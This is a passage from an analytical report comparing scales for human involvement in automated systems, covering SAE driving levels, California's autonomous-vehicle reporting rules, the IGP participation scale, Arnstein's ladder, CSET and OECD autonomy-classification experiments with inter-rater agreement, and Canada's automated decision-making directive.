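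According to Markey's office, frequent help from remote staff would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. It would not change a Level 4 rating. But how often a car needs help is important evidence about its autonomy, and the public doesn't have that information.

The companies stressed that their software can reject unsafe advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus while the bus's stop sign was extended. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. One incident cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that an assistant's mistake can lead a car to break the law even when the assistant isn't operating the controls.

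### California's disengagement counts

California used to require companies that tested automated cars on its roads to report *disengagements*, the moments when a person or the system ended automated driving. The figure looked like a measure of human intervention. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has now abolished the requirement, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why.

The rule covered every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, so the count depended on a company's habits as well as its software. If two companies had identical cars, but one told its test drivers to take over near every school and the other told them to wait until something went wrong, the more cautious company would report more disengagements and look worse. Differences in where companies test would also distort the comparison, because drivers have fewer reasons to take over on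 a quiet suburban street than in a busy city centre. The DMV concluded that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety.

The disengagement counts could not have supplied the information missing from the companies' letters anyway, because the software keeps driving while a remote assistant advises the car, so no disengagement occurs.

The new rules, which the DMV announced in April 2026, require different data. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a malfunction that keeps the software from reliably doing its part of the driving. This should remove most precautionary takeovers from the figures, although someone still has to judge whether a malfunction caused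 the takeover. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that what a company must report depends partly on its type of permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver.

The rules also set licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, whom the DMV defines in line with J3016 at the industry's request. The measures that the DMV lists do not include requests for remote advice. Regulators should therefore learn more about failures from the new data, but not how much routine help the cars receive.

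California departs from J3016 on who decides the level. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5. The DMV may use demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage to decide whether a vehicle qualifies. Without this provision, a manufacturer might avoid the rules by declaring that it had designed a feature for Level 2, even if the feature was capable of a higher level.

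### Objections to the levels

Critics object to Level 3 because it allows the person in the driver's seat to stop watching the road but requires them to take over promptly after an alert. SAE International compares noticing the alert to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring it. But someone who hears a fire alarm only has to leave the building, whereas a driver has to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing and steer through it, perhaps within seconds. The limited evidence for the lumberjack effect gives some reason to doubt that people will do this well. A Level 3 rating records that the manufacturer expects a person to take over, but it is not evidence that people can do so.

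Markey's office accuses Tesla of misleading customers by using the name "Full Self-Driving" for a feature that still needs constant human supervision. Under J3016, a production feature that its user must constantly supervise is Level 2 at most. SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for anything from a car with no driver to one that performs only part of the driving. It also rejects fractional levels such as 2.5 because they would obscure who has to do what. But J3016 is voluntary, and a company can choose a brand name that suggests a higher level than the one it assigns to the feature.

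Critics also object that numbered levels suggest each level is a stage on the way to the next. The Defense Science Board made the same objection about military systems. In August 2026, Waymo called the plan of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, took this as a criticism of Tesla, though Waymo had not named the company. Waymo is not a neutral judge of a competitor's strategy, but nothing in J3016 supports the idea that Level 2 is a necessary step towards Level 4.

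SAE International answers that the levels are nominal, meaning that the numbers only name categories. A higher number does not imply a better or more sophisticated feature, or one that should come later. This is only partly convincing, because the same document describes a "step-wise progression through the levels", and from Level 0 to Level 4 each level adds to what the software does at the level below. The levels are therefore an ordinal scale of how much of the driving task the software performs, for features with the same operational design domain. They cannot rank how advanced the technology is across different domains, as the airport shuttles show. Designers who borrow the driving levels for AI agents have to decide whether they want a nominal or an ordinal scale.

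The best defence of J3016 is that it classifies technical, not legal, responsibility for parts of the driving task and was not meant to measure human effort. Its first stated purpose is to clarify the driver's role. This defence answers the complaint that a Level 4 rating leaves out remote assistants, since their advice does not change who drives or who performs the fallback. The objection to Level 3 still stands, because assigning people a task is of little use if they cannot perform it reliably. A company that relies on this defence also cannot offer its Level 4 rating as evidence that its taxis need little human help.

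## The IGP scale for people who take part in making a technology

Anderson and Fort, who traced the loop labels back to missile engineering, designed the IGP scale to rate people rather than the machine. It grades the part each group plays in a "technology producing community", which can include anyone from the engineers to the customers. Levels of driving automation, by contrast, describe the software, so a driverless taxi's level doesn't change when remote assistants suggest its path.

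### The conflict inside the loop labels

According to Anderson and Fort, the loop labels combine two opposite views of a person. In one, she is a component of the system that engineers should replace once a machine can do her job. In the other, she is an overseer who stands outside the system and watches, steers or stops it. Engineers who hold the first view hope to need fewer people, whereas anyone who relies on oversight to keep AI ethical needs a person to remain as overseer.

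Anderson and Fort think this is why the labels have so many meanings. The labels describe a person as a component of some complexity if a machine can take over her work, and as someone with a degree of control from outside if it cannot yet do so. In both cases, they measure how dispensable she is. Anderson and Fort conclude that oversight is a poor defence, since it too will disappear as automation removes people. They ask why anybody would need an ethics of human relations to these systems if engineers did remove everyone.

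They go too far in calling this a logical contradiction. A bank can automate the arithmetic of a loan and still want an employee to check the result, because those are different tasks. But there is a real conflict when a company hopes to automate the oversight itself. Motional's remote agents are in this position, because their reviews can help train the software they assist.

The remedy draws on the philosopher Bruno Latour. A hammer depends on minerals, a tree, iron smelters and factories that its user rarely thinks about, and Latour wants ethics to recall these sources. Anderson and Fort argue that a person whom engineers treat as a component disappears into the product in the same way, along with her relationships and purposes. They propose expanding her role until she takes an active part in creating the technology, so that oversight would mean a community guiding its own work.

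### Three categories and 27 ratings

The name stands for Inclusion, Guidance and Persistence. Each category has three levels.

| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | *Replaceable*: the community thinks any other person could take her place | *Experienced*: it regards her as experienced in several activities | *Unique*: it develops the technology around her skills and life |
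| Guidance | *Tester*: the community merely registers her use of the system | *Trainer*: it implements her suggestions about the system | *Designer*: she designs complex parts of the system with others |
| Persistence | *Brief*: she contributes to one phase | *Sustained*: she contributes until the community reaches its goals | *Evolving*: she contributes as the work spreads into other communities |

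A rating lists the three levels in that order. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible ratings, from IGP111 to IGP333. A rater first decides which people belong to the community, then groups those who do similar things and gives each group its own rating. The rater can draw the boundary widely or narrowly, and may look only at a project's managers or at the miners who supply its raw materials.

Anderson and Fort work through two examples, a machine-learning project that relies on microworkers (people who do small online tasks such as labelling data) and the development of a self-driving car.

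| Project | Group | Rating | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced machine learning | Microworkers | IGP111 to IGP113 | Anyone could do the tasks; they only provide data; the data may serve one phase, the whole project or later projects |
| | Developers | IGP333 | The project depends on their special skills; they design complex parts; their work carries over into other projects |
| | End users | IGP122 | Anyone can be a user; developers seek their feedback; they can give it throughout the life of at least one version |
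| Self-driving car | Owners who drive | IGP121 | Anyone can be an owner; they have ways to give input; they do not take part for long |
| | Algorithm developers | IGP222 to IGP233 | The rating depends on what they contribute and for how long |
| | Remote assistants | IGP222 or IGP223 | They build up experience; the car carries out their suggestions; their contribution may reach beyond the project |
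| | Safety drivers | IGP112 or IGP113 | They have basic training and can do little more than press a stop button |

The safety drivers matter most to the argument. They can shut the car down, so Anderson and Fort consider them "in command" in the EU expert group's sense. But their rating is close to the bottom because they had no part in deciding how the car drives.

### What the three digits measure

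An Inclusion level depends mainly on how other people see someone. Guidance concerns what she does and what becomes of her suggestions, while Persistence can depend on how far others reuse her contribution after she leaves. A microworker who labels photographs for one afternoon can therefore get level 3 on Persistence because developers reuse the dataset years later. Developers have reused ImageNet, a set of millions of images labelled by workers on the Mechanical Turk platform, in this way. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that the labellers take part in every application that developers build on it. But the workers gain nothing from the higher level. A company could raise them from IGP111 to IGP113 by using their labels in a second product, without paying or even telling them.

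The car owners get only level 1 on Persistence because they do not take part for long themselves. Anderson and Fort base this rating on the people's involvement, but they base the microworkers' rating on the data. A rater who used the data for both groups could give the owners level 3, since a manufacturer may use recordings of their driving in its next model.

Level 2 on Guidance is also hard to apply. It is defined as the community implementing the person's suggestions. However, the end users qualify because developers ask for their feedback, and the car owners qualify because they have "input options". Both groups could qualify without ever having changed anything. The remote assistants qualify because the car follows their advice, but a new path around roadworks changes only one trip, not the software.

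The developers' ratings are also inconsistent. Developers in the crowdsourcing project get IGP333, while those who write the car's algorithms get IGP233 at most. Anderson and Fort do not explain the lower Inclusion level, yet they write that the car's safety drivers would be at IGP333 if the drivers had taken part in developing the algorithm.

The scale also has no level for people who take no part in making the technology. Anderson and Fort acknowledge that a community may build something malevolent, and assume that rating the people it harms would reveal this. But a passer-by whom surveillance software merely detects would get IGP111, the same rating as a microworker who is content with the job.

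The rule for ranking the four-function profiles, when applied to the three IGP categories, also leaves many ratings unranked relative to each other. It cannot order 162 of the 351 possible pairs of different ratings. For example, a microworker rated IGP113 is higher on Persistence, while an end user rated IGP122 is higher on Guidance. The digits add up to 5 for both, but treating the two ratings as equal for that reason assumes that a step in Persistence is worth as much as a step in Guidance.

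Anderson and Fort give no protocol for choosing between neighbouring levels and report no test of whether raters agree. They write that the reflection involved in deriving a rating matters more than the exact numbers. This is a fair defence of the scale as an aid to discussion, since a manager may learn something from trying to decide whether the labellers are replaceable. But they also want the rating to act as an incentive for communities to put people at the centre, and that gives companies a reason to choose the most flattering rating.

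No published study appears to have applied or criticised the scale. Chiodo and colleagues cite the article only for the term "human in command". Wilson and colleagues share the article's distrust of terms like "human in the loop" but propose a different remedy. They plan to survey people who work with AI about how often they override it and to observe them at work. This would produce evidence of what people do, which an IGP rater has to get from another source.

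### Arnstein's ladder and the power to decide

None of the nine IGP levels specifies who makes the final decision. A much older scale, in Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), has eight rungs ordered by how far citizens determine the final plan. Arnstein defined participation as "a categorical term for citizen power". She had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods.

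| Rung | Name | What citizens get | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulation | Seats on committees that officials use to win support | Nonparticipation |
| 2 | Therapy | Activities meant to correct their attitudes | Nonparticipation |
| 3 | Informing | News of the plan, often with no way to respond | Tokenism |
| 4 | Consultation | A chance to give opinions, with no assurance that they will count | Tokenism |
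| 5 | Placation | A chance to advise, while officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 6 | Partnership | The ability to negotiate with officials | Citizen power |
| 7 | Delegated power | A majority of the seats where decisions are made | Citizen power |
| 8 | Citizen control | Full managerial power | Citizen power |

Arnstein acknowledged that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc, and that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs with less sharp distinctions between them. Officials could hire poor residents at any rung, either to use their skills or to silence them. She also thought that therapy belonged below manipulation in some respects, so the order of the two lowest rungs is open to question.

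One of her cases, from New Haven, Connecticut, shows what the consultation rung covers. At a large and mostly hostile meeting, residents asked why they had played no part in drafting a grant proposal. The official in charge told them that the meeting was an example of participation in planning. He then called for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood.

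In Denver, planners assumed that residents who bought from expensive local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners and residents together replaced the education programme with a plan for new credit institutions.

Both cases are consultations, but only Denver's changed the plan. The ladder therefore grades whether citizens have a guaranteed say, not whether they had any effect. The Guidance category of the IGP scale distinguishes the two cities but does not show whether citizens were guaranteed a say. The table adds two imaginary cases. Arnstein placed the two cities on the ladder, and the other ratings are one reasonable reading of the definitions.

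| Case | IGP Guidance | Arnstein's ladder |
|---|---|---|
| New Haven: residents vote on a finished proposal | 1 | 4 |
| Denver: residents' objections change the plan | 2 | 4 |
| An engineer designs a complex component but has no say in whether or how the company uses it | 3 | 5 at most |
| A residents' board can veto a city's AI system but designs no part of it | 1 | 6 or higher |

The IGP scale and the ladder rank the engineer and the board in opposite orders. The Guidance level would mislead a city that wanted to know whether residents could stop the system. A company that wanted to know who had shaped its software would learn little from the ladder.

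### Participation in the design of AI

AI researchers have built several frameworks of their own, but they have not agreed on what counts as meaningful participation. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) noted this lack of clarity in *Power to the People?* and warned that companies could co-opt participation.

Researchers disagree about whether data labelling counts as participation. Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, by which they mean a long-term partnership. They count labelling as work that often goes unacknowledged, and argue that labellers should be asked for consent and paid fairly. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, excludes projects from his atlas of participatory AI if people only supply data and have no influence over decisions. As a compromise, the IGP scale includes labellers but gives them its lowest level on Guidance,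 which keeps their work visible without implying that they influenced decisions.

The most detailed framework comes from Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. It has four modes:

- *Consult*: people state preferences, for instance by ranking policies.
- *Include*: they deliberate about options that someone else has defined.
- *Collaborate*: they help to create the candidate designs.
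- *Own*: they shape the process and decide the outcome.

A rater applies these modes to four questions: why the project needs participation, what is open to discussion, who is involved and what form the participation takes. A project can collaborate with people on one question and only consult them on another. Delgado and colleagues, unlike Arnstein, do not treat the top of the scale as the right goal for every project.

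They used the framework to code 80 research articles that reported participatory methods in the design of an AI system.

| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help to set the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, such as its features, objectives or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project, as members of a community | 3 |
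| Rule out the use of AI | 0 |

In 74 of the projects, the project leaders chose the participants. The zero in the last row partly reflects the sample, because a project that had dropped AI would be unlikely to appear in articles on designing an AI system. Two of the researchers coded the articles and settled their differences by discussion, so the study does not measure how often independent raters would agree. However, most of the rows record fairly plain facts, and a few doubtful codes could not explain the gap between 80 and 8.

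Interviews with 12 people who had worked on such projects suggest why the gap exists. Senior managers set company targets, academics had to publish quickly, and time and money were short everywhere. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours" and argued that this was better than nothing. That may be true, since a short conversation can reveal a mistaken assumption, as it did in Denver. But people who spend two hours discussing the layout of a screen will not find out whether the model behind it has the wrong objective.

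Mushkani's atlas gives a different picture of how common consultation is. Of its 131 projects, he classes 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design and only 6 as public consultation. Much of the difference probably comes from his rules for including projects. He includes a project only if public documents describe a way for people to influence decisions, and he concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work. He also searched mainly in English and German, and warns against treating the atlas as a census.

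Both studies nevertheless find that people outside the development team seldom take part in building the model. Mushkani records 85 projects with participation in defining the problem, 16 with participation in model training and 9 with participation in model development. *Participatory AI* (2025) reports the same pattern in individual cases. In a manufacturing project, the researchers alone chose the technical methods. In an agricultural project, farmers had no input into the model's architecture or its synthetic training data. An education project was a partial exception, because students' annotations directly shaped how the model specialised.

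At least one later paper uses the four modes, and it shows how easily their meaning shifts. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) applies them to 59 works that use imagined futures to study technology, and places 21 at "consult" and 17 at "collaborate". Its definition of "consult" includes deliberation about predefined policy options, which Delgado and colleagues give as an example of "include". A workshop of this kind could therefore be rated level 1 in the 2025 review and level 2 in Delgado and colleagues' review, so differences between the two reviews' totals would partly reflect the change in wording.

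### How a consultation that changes nothing gets recorded

Officials can count attendance more easily than influence. Arnstein complained that they measured participation by how many people came to meetings, took brochures home or answered questionnaires. The residents had "participated in participation", and the officials had evidence that they had gone through the required motions. Sloane and colleagues describe a similar risk where cities require workshops before approving a building project. A workshop can formally meet the requirement but become a performance in which the experts ignore what people tell them. They call the misuse of such exercises "participation-washing".

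Even an honest survey can mislead if the organisers have already fixed the options. In Arnstein's day, survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds for small children. Most of the women did not know what else they could ask for, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. The AI projects that asked people only about the interface have the same weakness. Their records may accurately show what participants preferred, but not whether they wanted the system.

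*The urban right to AI* (2026), which adapts Arnstein's ladder to AI, places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports on the ladder's middle, tokenistic rungs when they create no enforceable right to influence decisions. Mushkani declines to score the quality of participation. He instead asks for a record of at least the project's stage, the groups that took part, the decisions they influenced, and the mechanism that turned their input into decisions. He considers a record insufficient if it lacks the stage, the decisions influenced or the mechanism.

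Suppose the bank with the loan software invites its loan officers to a workshop on the next version. The bank could truthfully report that they participated in the design. Mushkani's rule would also require it to name a decision, such as the score below which the software advises refusal, and explain how the officers' views affected that decision. If the developers had fixed the score a month earlier and only wanted comments on the colour of the warning, the record would show this.

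*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) goes further and counts only documented influence that someone can link to a change in the system or its governance. This standard would exclude New Haven's show of hands and include Denver's new plan. It could also miss real power. If a residents' board examines a system it could have stopped and approves it unchanged, there is no change to trace. A record of participation therefore needs to include who could have refused the system, as well as what changed.

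## A survey experiment on whether people assign the same level

Anderson and Fort did not test whether two raters would give the same group of people the same IGP rating. In late 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, ran a similar test on scales that rate whole AI systems. CSET had developed the scales with the US Department of Homeland Security and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its members on economic policy. The department wanted to know which AI systems needed the most attention, and the OECD was preparing a classification of AI systems for policymakers.

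### One paragraph per system, four frameworks

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) describes an experiment in which CSET recruited 361 people in the US through Mechanical Turk, the platform whose workers had labelled ImageNet. Only 13% reported high familiarity with AI. Each respondent read one of four frameworks and used it to classify several systems, which produced 1,831 classifications.

The respondents worked from one-paragraph descriptions. In the one on credit scoring, for instance, software turns rules and payment histories into a score and a recommendation, and a person reviews both and decides whether to grant the loan. Others described a naval missile defence system, a program that plays the board game Go, and a tool that finds icebergs in satellite images.

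All four frameworks graded a system's autonomy and its impact, meaning its possible consequences for safety, security, rights and an organisation's work. CSET's *Classifying AI Systems – Survey Questionnaire* sets out in full how the frameworks differed.

| Framework | Autonomy levels | Systems | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High, medium, low, none | 15 | Long definitions, no worked examples |
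| B | Significant, some, minimal | 8 | Short definitions, three worked examples |
| C | Action, decision, perception | 8 | Same definitions and examples as B |
| D | High, medium, low | 7 | Seven more characteristics to classify |

Framework C names each level after the last step that the software completes without a person:

- *Action*: the software processes its input, makes a decision and carries it out.
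- *Decision*: the software produces a prediction or recommendation, and a person has to act on it.
- *Perception*: the software flags information, and a person evaluates it, decides and acts.

The definition of autonomy excludes set-up and routine maintenance, so these levels cover the operation role but not the people who built the system.

Aiken counted a rating as consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level, and as accurate if at least 65% chose the level that experts had assigned. Three to five experts usually classified each system, and CSET combined their answers into one. Respondents can meet the 65% threshold and still disagree often. If 65% choose one level and the rest split evenly between two others, two respondents picked at random have about a 48% chance of agreeing (0.65² + 0.175² + 0.175²).

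### Agreement on impact but not on autonomy

Respondents using Framework C assigned a consistent impact level to five of the eight systems, but a consistent autonomy level to only two. The average respondent matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings and 48% of autonomy ratings. Someone guessing at random among three levels would match them about 33% of the time.

The autonomy result depends heavily on how much agreement counts as consistent. When Aiken lowered the threshold to a simple majority, the number of systems with a consistent autonomy level more than doubled under Framework C, to at least five of the eight. Respondents often leaned towards one level, but a large minority chose another.

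CSET gave only some of the people who used Framework A a summary rubric, a grid that briefly described every combination of autonomy and impact. Those without it matched the experts on 43% of ratings, significantly less often than those who had it. This is the best supported of the experiment's findings about design, because both groups used the same framework on the same systems. In the rubrics for B and C, darker cells marked systems that need more oversight, so two officials who disagreed about a level could also disagree about how closely to watch the system.

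Lack of expertise does not seem to explain why respondents had trouble rating autonomy. Those who said they knew more about AI were no more accurate. Eleven US government officials also took the survey, and they agreed on 57% of impact ratings but only 29% of autonomy ratings. Eleven people are too few for reliable percentages, but the gap is in the same direction as among the other respondents.

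The worked examples in CSET's questionnaire suggest a better explanation. One program scans network traffic for malware and reports its predictions to administrators, which puts it at the decision level. Another scans a dataset for personal information and reports what it flags to an operator, which puts it at the perception level. Both programs tell a person what they found, and a flag is also a prediction that something is there, so a rater has to rely on the description's wording. The systems with consistent autonomy ratings tended to be at the highest level, where this distinction does not arise.

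### The drug-interaction predictor

Respondents who used Framework D reached the 65% bar on autonomy for only one system, Caster. It uses molecular data to predict which drugs will interact, and scientists then evaluate its output. Of these respondents, 76% rated its autonomy as medium, while the experts rated it as low.

Framework D defines medium autonomy as providing "predictions or recommendations for human action" and low autonomy as identifying "information for human decision-making". Caster is described as predicting interactions, so the respondents' answer fits the wording at least as well as the experts'. An expert could reply that a prediction scientists still have to evaluate is only information for their decision, and the definitions allow that reading too.

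Neither the respondents' agreement nor the experts' status made their answers valid. Aiken considers accuracy the weaker of the two measures, partly because the experts had disagreed among themselves. The 48% figure for autonomy is best read as agreement with a small panel, not the share of correct answers.

### Whether descriptive labels helped

According to Aiken, respondents classified autonomy better when the levels had descriptive names than when they were called high, medium and low. But Framework A, which used the plain names, also had longer definitions, a fourth level and no worked examples. Its respondents also rated a different set of systems. For example, the survey included the Go program only in the second round, after the test of Framework A. Respondents classified that program's autonomy consistently under at least one of Frameworks B and C.

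Comparing B with C avoids these problems because they use the same definitions, examples and systems, and differ only in the names of the autonomy levels. The advantage nearly disappears in this comparison. Aiken found that consistency on autonomy varied mainly between A and the other two, and that individual accuracy was similar for B and C. Framework C's higher overall consistency came mostly from impact, for which both frameworks used identical names and definitions. Descriptive names for autonomy might have made the whole task easier, but with only eight systems, the difference could also be due to chance.

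The experiment therefore gives some support to using short definitions and worked examples together, but very little to the names themselves. *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, the summary on the OECD's website, is more careful than the original report and refers only to "some evidence" for descriptive levels.

### The OECD's conflicting results

An early CSET memo to the OECD, *OECD Classification Framework* (11 January 2021), lists autonomy among the characteristics that respondents classified well. It covers the first 38 people to use Framework D, each of whom had classified three systems. Classification counted as successful when a majority of respondents matched the experts, and the memo reports two systems as exceptions.

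The lower threshold explains part of the contradiction. In the final data, one of the seven systems has a consistent autonomy level under Framework D, or three if a simple majority is enough. If the memo covered the same seven systems, its two exceptions would leave five with a consistent level, so the early respondents probably also agreed with each other more than later ones did. The final report is better evidence because it uses more data and applies one fixed threshold to every characteristic.

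Even the final results for Framework D may make it look better than it is, because the people who found it most confusing may never have submitted a rating. According to the memo, 48% of all unfinished surveys came from people who gave up on this framework after reading it or during their first classification, compared with 10% from people who gave up after reading one of the others.

The OECD then ran its own public test in June 2021 and invited people from government, business, universities and civil society. *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (OECD, 2022) reports 151 complete classifications of seven systems. On average, 56% of participants gave the same answer on autonomy and 58% on the degree of human involvement. Only the quality and appropriateness of the data had lower agreement than autonomy. The Go program was the only system for which more than 65% agreed on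 the autonomy level. Twenty-six people classified the credit-scoring system, and no autonomy level got more than half of their answers.

The final OECD framework has four levels of "action autonomy", which it also links to the loop labels. With none, the software cannot act on its output, and a person uses or ignores it at will. At the low level ("human-in-the-loop"), it acts if a person agrees. At the medium level ("human-on-the-loop"), it acts unless a person vetoes, and at the high level ("human-out-of-the-loop") it acts without anyone. Low and medium correspond to Baum and Laux's gate and switch. The same word can therefore mean different things in the OECD's framework and in the version that CSET tested:

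| What the software does | Framework C | Framework D | OECD, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags information for a person to assess | Perception | Low | None |
| Recommends, and a person acts | Decision | Medium | None |
| Acts if a person agrees | No clear level | No clear level | Low |
| Acts unless a person vetoes | No clear level | No clear level | Medium |
| Acts without a person | Action | High | High |

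Caster would move from low or medium to none, although nothing about the software has changed.

The OECD's own ratings also vary. Slides for the public consultation, *The OECD Framework for Classifying AI systems* (2021), rate a credit-scoring system as low and a hiring system as medium, because the hiring system makes a recommendation and a person decides. The credit-scoring system in CSET's survey also makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. The OECD's final report, from February 2022, still rates credit scoring as low, but the slides from that month's launch event, *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), rate it as medium, with a human on the loop.

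Any of these ratings could be right for some bank. If the loan officer reads the score and enters her own decision, the autonomy level is none. If the software issues the loan once she approves, the level is low, and if it issues the loan unless she objects in time, the level is medium. The phrase "a credit-scoring system" does not specify which of these happens. The OECD concluded from its test that the framework suits specific applications better than generic systems, and the credit-scoring example shows how specific the description has to be.

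### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages like these have a weakness, because raters who pay no attention to the systems will still agree some of the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now known as *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two raters each place 100 systems on a three-level scale, and each rates 20 as low, 60 as medium and 20 as high. If their ratings were independent, the expected share of agreement would be 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.44, or 44 systems. If they actually agree on 60, kappa is (0.60 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or about 0.29, which means they achieved about 29% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

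The correction for chance agreement is largest when raters put nearly everything at one level. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. If both raters pass every item, kappa is undefined, because the ratings don't show whether they could have recognised a failure.

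Kappa works for two raters. For larger groups, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which makes a similar correction. It can also take the order of levels into account, so that confusing low with high counts as a worse disagreement than confusing low with medium. Alpha can be much lower than raw agreement. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), people judged whether chatbots referred explicitly to having a relationship with the user. They agreed 95.57% of the time, but alpha was only 0.101.

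Aiken reports how often pairs of respondents agreed, without a correction for chance. The lowest figure is 28%, for the autonomy of two image-analysis systems under Framework A. That framework had four levels, so random guessing would give 25% agreement. The highest is 94%, for the impact of the missile defence system.

Chance might also explain part of why respondents agreed more on impact than on autonomy. Users of Framework D were reluctant to call any system's activity non-critical, even when experts considered it so. If respondents were equally reluctant to choose low impact, they would agree more often without being any better at telling systems apart. A kappa or alpha for each characteristic would show how much of the difference remains after correcting for chance.

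### Two coding studies from 2026

Agreement on autonomy was also low in a more recent test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveys AI systems that carry out scientific research. An independent second coder rated a random sample of ten systems and agreed with the original autonomy rating for five of them. The two ratings of what each system's makers had released, such as code and data, agreed for nine. The survey therefore treats autonomy as a coarse label and gives more prominence to what the makers released. Ten systems are too few for a precise estimate, but the result gives no sign that working from research papers instead of one-paragraph descriptions solves the problem of low agreement.

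Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, used a procedure that leaves less to the rater's judgement. They asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI in their work and where they did not, and 448 of them gave usable answers. The researchers then coded 1,535 responses by the highest level of autonomy that the developer would accept:

1. AI has no role.
2. AI suggests, and the developer decides and does the work.
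3. AI does the work, but the result takes effect only after the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes.
5. AI decides and acts by itself.

The procedure was a fixed list of tests, and the first test a response met determined its code. One test was whether the developer required approval before the AI could proceed. A table listed the wording to look for. The procedure also allowed intermediate codes, so a response that let the AI act but mentioned neither approval nor a veto was coded as 3–4. CSET's respondents could not choose an intermediate code when a description fell between two levels.

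Explicit rules like these should help raters agree, because they settle many borderline cases in advance. But Choudhuri and colleagues rated written preferences, not working systems. A developer who writes that she must approve every change has already stated the fact that separates level 3 from level 4. Someone rating the bank's loan software would first have to find out whether it waits for the officer's approval, and a manager and a loan officer might give different answers.

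## Legal requirements for a human role in automated decisions

The Microsoft developers surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues said how much autonomy they would accept from AI. Governments have written similar choices into rules for software that helps decide on loans, jobs and visas. Canada's federal government uses a four-level scale, while the EU and the UK use a single threshold.

### Canada's four impact levels

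The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers software that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one. The directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

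Before a department uses such a system, it must complete a questionnaire and publish the result. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, answers to 65 questions about risk add up to a raw score of at most 169.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project, such as the reasons for automation | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
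| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people's rights, health, finances and so on | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department does to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, gives the impact level: up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

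The level then determines the human role. The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table compares the April 2023 version with a draft of the amendments in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| Impact level | April 2023 version | November 2024 draft |
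|---|---|---|
| I and II | The system may decide without a person's direct involvement | The same, but people take part in quality assurance and can override decisions |
| III and IV | The process must include specific points where a person intervenes, and a person must make the final decision | The process must include clearly defined human involvement. People check the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and can override it, and a person must make the final decision |

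Both versions have four levels of impact but only two human roles. In Baum and Laux's terms, Levels III and IV require a gate, because no decision can result unless a person makes it. Levels III and IV differ in other ways, such as who must approve the system. In both versions, the department's deputy head must approve Level III systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve Level IV systems.

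Small differences in the score can remove the requirement for a human decision. A project with a raw score of 90 (53% of the maximum) is at Level III. If it earns 62 points for mitigation, its score falls to 76.5 (45%), which puts it at Level II. Only 10 of the mitigation points concern consultation, so a department could consult nobody and still qualify for the deduction.

The department that wants to use the system also rates it. Under the instructions, it must choose the lowest-scoring option for any question it can't answer. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, but not knowing the answer to a risk question can lower the system's impact level. Publication and expert review of systems at Level II and above give outsiders some chance to notice when this happens.

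### A Level II system in which officers decide every case

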